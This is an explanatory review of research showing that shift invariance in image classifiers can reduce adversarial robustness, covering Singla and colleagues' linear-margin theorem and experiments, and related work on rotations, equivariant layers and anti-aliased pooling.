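FLC pooling made CIFAR-10 networks steadier under shifts and, after FGSM training, harder to attack. But *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) argues that a network that gives the same answer wherever a pattern appears can be easier to fool with small changes to the pixels. The paper's theory covers only circular shifts.

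Chaman and Dokmanić note that a shift too small to see can still change an image's pixel values a lot. If grey is 0 and white is 1, moving a single white pixel by one position on a grey background gives an L2 change of 1.41. An adversarial change is often far smaller, but the attacker chooses its direction. Training or designing a network to ignore one kind of change therefore doesn't guarantee that it ignores the other.

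### Two dots on a grey background

In Singla and colleagues' example, there are two classes with one image each, a white dot on grey and a black dot on grey. Each image has d pixels, with grey as 0, white as 1 and black as −1.

A linear classifier computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the pixels, and compares it with a threshold. If the squared weights sum to 1, the gap between the scores of the two classes is called the margin. When the threshold is in the middle of the gap, an attacker has to change the image with the closest score by an L2 distance of half the margin to reach the threshold.

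If the dot never moves, the best classifier puts all its weight on the dot's pixel, which gives scores of 1 and −1 and a margin of 2. That classifier fails if every shifted copy must get the same label, as a row of four pixels shows.

| Weights | Scores of the white dot in its four positions | Scores of the black dot | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | ½, ½, ½, ½ | −½, −½, −½, −½ | 1 |

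Singla and colleagues prove that equal weights are always best. They define the constant component of a row x, which is its mean brightness multiplied by √d, as

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d) / √d

The proof has four steps:

1. Take any weights w whose squares sum to 1, and average the scores of all d shifts of an image x. Every weight meets every pixel value once, so the average is f(w) × f(x).
2. The lowest score among the shifts of the brighter image is at most that image's average, and the highest score among the shifts of the darker image is at least that image's average.
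3. The margin is therefore at most f(w) times the difference between the constant components of the two images.
4. The largest possible value of f(w) is 1, which requires equal weights. With equal weights, every shift of an image has the same score, so the margin equals the full difference.

A linear classifier that treats all shifts alike can therefore use only mean brightness. The constant components of the two dot images are 1/√d and −1/√d, so the margin falls from 2 to 2/√d.

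The loss depends on how many shifts must share a label. If the dot can appear in only m positions, the same reasoning gives equal weights on those positions and a margin of 2/√m.

| Shifts that must get the same label | Positions of the dot | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Up to 1 pixel in each direction | 9 | 0.67 |
| Up to 3 pixels in each direction | 49 | 0.29 |
| All shifts of a 28-by-28 image | 784 | 0.071 |
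| All shifts of a 224-by-224 image | 50,176 | 0.0089 |

Invariance to a camera's slight movement therefore lowers adversarial robustness much less than invariance to every circular shift does, and the reduction doesn't grow with the size of the image.

Against a fully shift-invariant classifier, the attack is almost invisible. The white dot is about 128 steps brighter than the grey on the usual 0–255 scale. Darkening 128 other pixels by one step each cancels this difference, and the classifier then scores the picture as a black dot or a tie.

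Singla and colleagues also trained real networks on the two images and searched for the smallest L2 change that altered each network's label. A fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from every pixel, needed a change of about 1. Its adversarial images looked plain grey, so changing the label was reasonable. A fully shift-invariant CNN needed a change of only about 1/√d, half the margin in the theorem, and its adversarial images still showed the original dot.

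### From linear classifiers to very wide networks

A shift-invariant CNN can separate the dots robustly because its boundary need not be linear. For example, one filter could respond only to pixels brighter than 0.5 and another only to pixels darker than −0.5, and the network could compare their average responses. An attacker would then have to change the image by at least 0.5, however large the image is. The fragility therefore comes from the boundary that training finds, which leaves open why training would find a linear one.

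Singla and colleagues answer this for infinitely wide networks, using the neural tangent kernel. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Earlier work showed that, under certain conditions, training a very wide network is equivalent to fitting the data with a kernel that depends only on the network's design and initial weights. When the training set is just an image x and its negative −x, the trained network gives a new image z the label of whichever training image is more similar to z, as measured by the kernel.

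For a fully connected network with two layers, the kernel is

k(z, x) = (1/π) × (2 z·x (π − φ) + ‖z‖ ‖x‖ sin φ)

where φ is the angle between z and x. Replacing x with −x changes the angle to π − φ but leaves its sine the same. The sine terms cancel when one similarity is subtracted from the other:

k(z, x) − k(z, −x) = 2 z·x

The boundary is therefore linear, and it lies at a distance of 1 from each dot image. For the convolutional network, the kernel averages k over every pairing of a patch in z with a patch in x. Each pairing contributes a term of the same linear form, and together they give

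K(z, x) − K(z, −x) = (2q/d²) × (sum of z) × (sum of x)

where q is the number of weights in a filter. Only the two sums remain, so the network again compares mean brightness and the distance is 1/√d.

The nonlinear parts cancel because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t for any number t. In a two-layer network without bias terms, the difference between the outputs for an image and its negative is therefore linear in the image, and averaging over all positions reduces it to a multiple of the image's mean.

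The theorem assumes infinite width, two layers, no bias terms, normally distributed initial weights, wrap-around convolution and a final average over all positions. It also assumes the simplest function that fits the two labels exactly. The two training images must be exact negatives, and neither can have a mean brightness of zero, since this kernel could not then tell them apart. Leaving out bias terms excludes the robust solution with thresholds at 0.5 and −0.5. The trained CNN in the dot experiment did not meet all these assumptions and was just as fragile, so the effect probably extends beyond them. The theorem doesn't show that the effect extends to deep networks trained on thousands of varied photographs.

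### Fully connected and convolutional networks on real images

Singla and colleagues therefore used PGD to attack trained networks on five datasets, under L2 and L-infinity limits. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST small pictures of clothes, and SVHN photographed house numbers. In each row of the table, the less invariant networks kept more of their accuracy as the attack grew stronger.

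| Data | Less invariant | More invariant | Shift consistency | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | One convolutional layer | 16–21% against 100% by design | Filter size, shared weights, pooling |
| MNIST | 28×28 filters, no padding | The same filters, padding of 28 | 18% against 98% | Number of positions averaged |
| SVHN | Fully connected | ResNets | Not given | Depth, design, clean accuracy |
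| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, Sparse-MLP | ResNets | 35% and 29% against over 75% | Depth, design, clean accuracy |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | Other CNNs | 78% against over 85% | Depth, design, clean accuracy |
| ImageNet | Two vision transformers | Two ResNets | 84% and 78% against 87% and 88% | Attention, patches, normalisation |

The padding experiment comes closest to isolating invariance, because the number and size of the filters stay the same. A 28-by-28 filter fits on an MNIST image in only one position, so without padding the convolutional layer is the same as a fully connected one. Circular padding gives the filter more positions, and the network averages the responses. Consistency stayed between 15% and 22% for paddings up to 12, then rose to 30% at 16, 38% at 20, 71% at 24 and 98% at 28. The more invariant networks were less robust.

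However, MNIST digits are centred, so their position is useful information that a shift-invariant network can't use. Shift invariance might lower robustness less where position carries no information about the class. The dataset is also very simple, and a filter as large as the image is unlike those in practical CNNs.

The comparison between fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST controls fairly well for accuracy, because both kinds of network had similar accuracy on unaltered images, but it doesn't control for design. A convolutional filter covers a small patch and uses the same weights at every position, which affects what the network learns as well as how it responds to shifts.

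The larger networks differ in too many ways to identify the cause of their different robustness. On SVHN, the ResNets were much more accurate than the fully connected networks on unaltered images but less accurate under strong attacks. They may have learned useful but fragile features that a weaker classifier misses. The same objection applies to AlexNet on ImageNet. Singla and colleagues did check one other possible explanation for the AlexNet result, batch normalisation, which other researchers had linked to adversarial vulnerability. AlexNet was also more robust than VGG networks without batch normalisation, so batch normalisation cannot be the whole explanation.

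For the small networks and SVHN, PGD used ten steps and one random start. As with the anti-aliasing defences, AutoAttack would be a better check that PGD was equally effective against each design. These networks had no adversarial training either, so the experiments provide little evidence about how much robustness such training can add to an invariant network.

### Dimension, margin and a case where invariance helps

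Training a shift-invariant network resembles training an ordinary one on every shifted copy of each image. These copies may occupy more dimensions than the original images, and earlier work links adversarial vulnerability to the number of dimensions the data occupy. Singla and colleagues used rows of 2,000 values to test whether shifts lower robustness by adding dimensions.

In one dataset, each class contained n random, mutually orthogonal rows. The shifted copies of even a single row span all 2,000 dimensions. In another, the rows were sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. Shifting a wave gives a mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, so the shifts add no dimensions. The table shows the average L2 change needed to fool each network.

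| Data and network | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rows, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random rows, CNN | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, CNN | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

Shift invariance doesn't always lower robustness. The CNN was two to three times as fragile on the random rows, but two to three times as robust on the waves.

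The waves also show how far a trained CNN can depart from the linear theorem. Every complete wave has a mean of zero, so a shift-invariant linear classifier could not separate the two classes. The CNN must have used a nonlinear boundary, and that boundary was farther from the data than the fully connected network's. A filter tuned to one frequency, followed by ReLU and an average, can measure a wave's strength regardless of its position, which suits this task.

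A third dataset separates dimension from margin. Each row is the sum of a direction shared by its class, with strength p, and a random direction of its own. Adding rows increases the dimension, but the margin is always at least √2 × p. Singla and colleagues tested only fully connected networks on this dataset because they could not control the margin of the shifted copies.

| n | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 |
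|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.106 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.181 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.094 | 0.121 | 0.181 |
| 200 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 0.112 | 0.170 |

When p was 0.3, quadrupling the number of rows barely changed robustness. With no shared direction, the best linear boundary lies 1/√(2n) from each row, which gives 0.100, 0.071 and 0.050, close to the measured distances in the first column. Margin therefore predicts robustness better than dimension does in this test. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that shift invariance lowers robustness when the shifted copies reduce the margin between classes. That margin is hard to measure for photographs, so the explanation is harder to test on ImageNet.

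### Rotations and the loss of clean accuracy

In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) found a similar conflict in networks that learned invariance from training images with random rotations, shifts or both. As the rotations and shifts used in training grew larger, the networks became more invariant to them but less robust to PGD attacks. On MNIST, training with rotations of up to 180 degrees lowered accuracy under attack from about 65% to 20%. Adversarial training with larger perturbations made the networks more robust but less invariant to rotations and shifts.

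The next table gives their results for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 180 degrees and PGD limited to 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered images | Rotated images | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.89% | 33.99% | 0.05% |
| Ordinary, with rotations | 85.00% | 83.78% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 80.08% | 33.07% | 44.88% |
| PGD, with rotations | 54.60% | 53.69% | 32.79% |
| Rotations, then gradual combined training | 66.58% | 63.04% | 37.16% |

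Adding rotations to PGD training reduced accuracy under attack by 12 points and clean accuracy by 25. As a share of clean accuracy, accuracy under attack rose from 56% to 60%. At this attack strength, the network seems to have become worse at the task in general rather than easier to fool on the images it could classify.

The last row supports this reading. Kamath and colleagues started from a network trained with rotations, then increased both the rotation range and the attack strength in stages. This gave 12 points more clean accuracy and 4 points more robust accuracy than combining the two kinds of training from the start. Part of the original loss in accuracy therefore came from how hard the combined task was to learn. Training for the two goals one after the other failed because the network lost most of what it had learned in the earlier stage.

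Their experiments with shifts have a related problem. They randomly shifted each image by up to half its width, which could push part of the object out of the frame, and left the gap black. A network trained on such images has to learn from incomplete objects as well as learn to ignore position.

Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off in a statistical model. One feature matches the correct label with probability p and never moves, while many weaker features change places when the input shifts. If accuracy under attack is at least 1 − η, accuracy on shifted inputs is at most ηp/(1 − p). This limit is severe when p is close to one half. But when p is 0.9, a classifier that uses only the fixed feature can score 90% on both measures and is perfectly invariant. So the theorem limits accuracy on shifted inputs but doesn't show that invariance itself lowers adversarial robustness.

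Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) report the opposite effect for built-in symmetry. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, they added layers that respond consistently to rotations and changes of scale, and they report higher accuracy under FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. Kamath and colleagues varied the range of movements in training instead of the layers, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Wang and colleagues' best design also runs several kinds of layer side by side, which could help for reasons other than symmetry.

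Part of their theory shows that the gradient of the margin has the same size for every transformed copy of an image. Robustness is therefore equal across the copies, but not necessarily high. The linear classifier for the dots has this property too, since every shift of the white dot is 1/√d from the boundary.

Shift invariance can protect against attacks that move the image. Michaeli and colleagues describe shifting an image until the network's answer changes as a very easy black-box attack, one that needs no knowledge of the network's internals. Their alias-free network resists this attack by design when the shifts are circular. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, similarly found that networks designed to handle rotations were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks.

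### How anti-aliasing can still help

The CNN in the dot example is invariant because it filters every position and averages the responses. Strided subsampling does not contribute to its fragility. The attack on the linear boundary slightly darkens the whole image, and a uniform change in brightness has the lowest possible frequency, so neither blur pooling nor FLC pooling would remove it. By contrast, the attack on the toy edge filter was a very fine pattern that a stride turned into uniform shading, and a suitable filter before the stride would have removed the pattern.

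Invariance and low aliasing are separate properties. Adaptive polyphase sampling, for example, makes a network invariant to circular shifts without removing aliasing. Blurring before a stride usually increases invariance and reduces aliasing, and it also makes the network less responsive to fine detail. The added invariance may reduce the margin, while the weaker response to fine detail may make attacks harder. Singla and colleagues' result doesn't show which effect is larger.

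Later evidence from pooling layers mostly suggests that shift invariance improves adversarial robustness, although much of FLC pooling's robustness came from avoiding catastrophic overfitting. Saha and Gokhale compared pooling methods in a ResNet-34 and found that networks with more stable predictions under shifts were generally more robust. Their networks all shared one basic design, so the comparison is closer than one between AlexNet and ResNet, but the pooling methods also differed in how they filtered and combined values.

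A better test would replace the ordinary strides in a ResNet with adaptive polyphase sampling, keep the filters and training the same, and attack both versions. The attack would also have to target the sampling layer's choice of grid, which standard PGD might miss.
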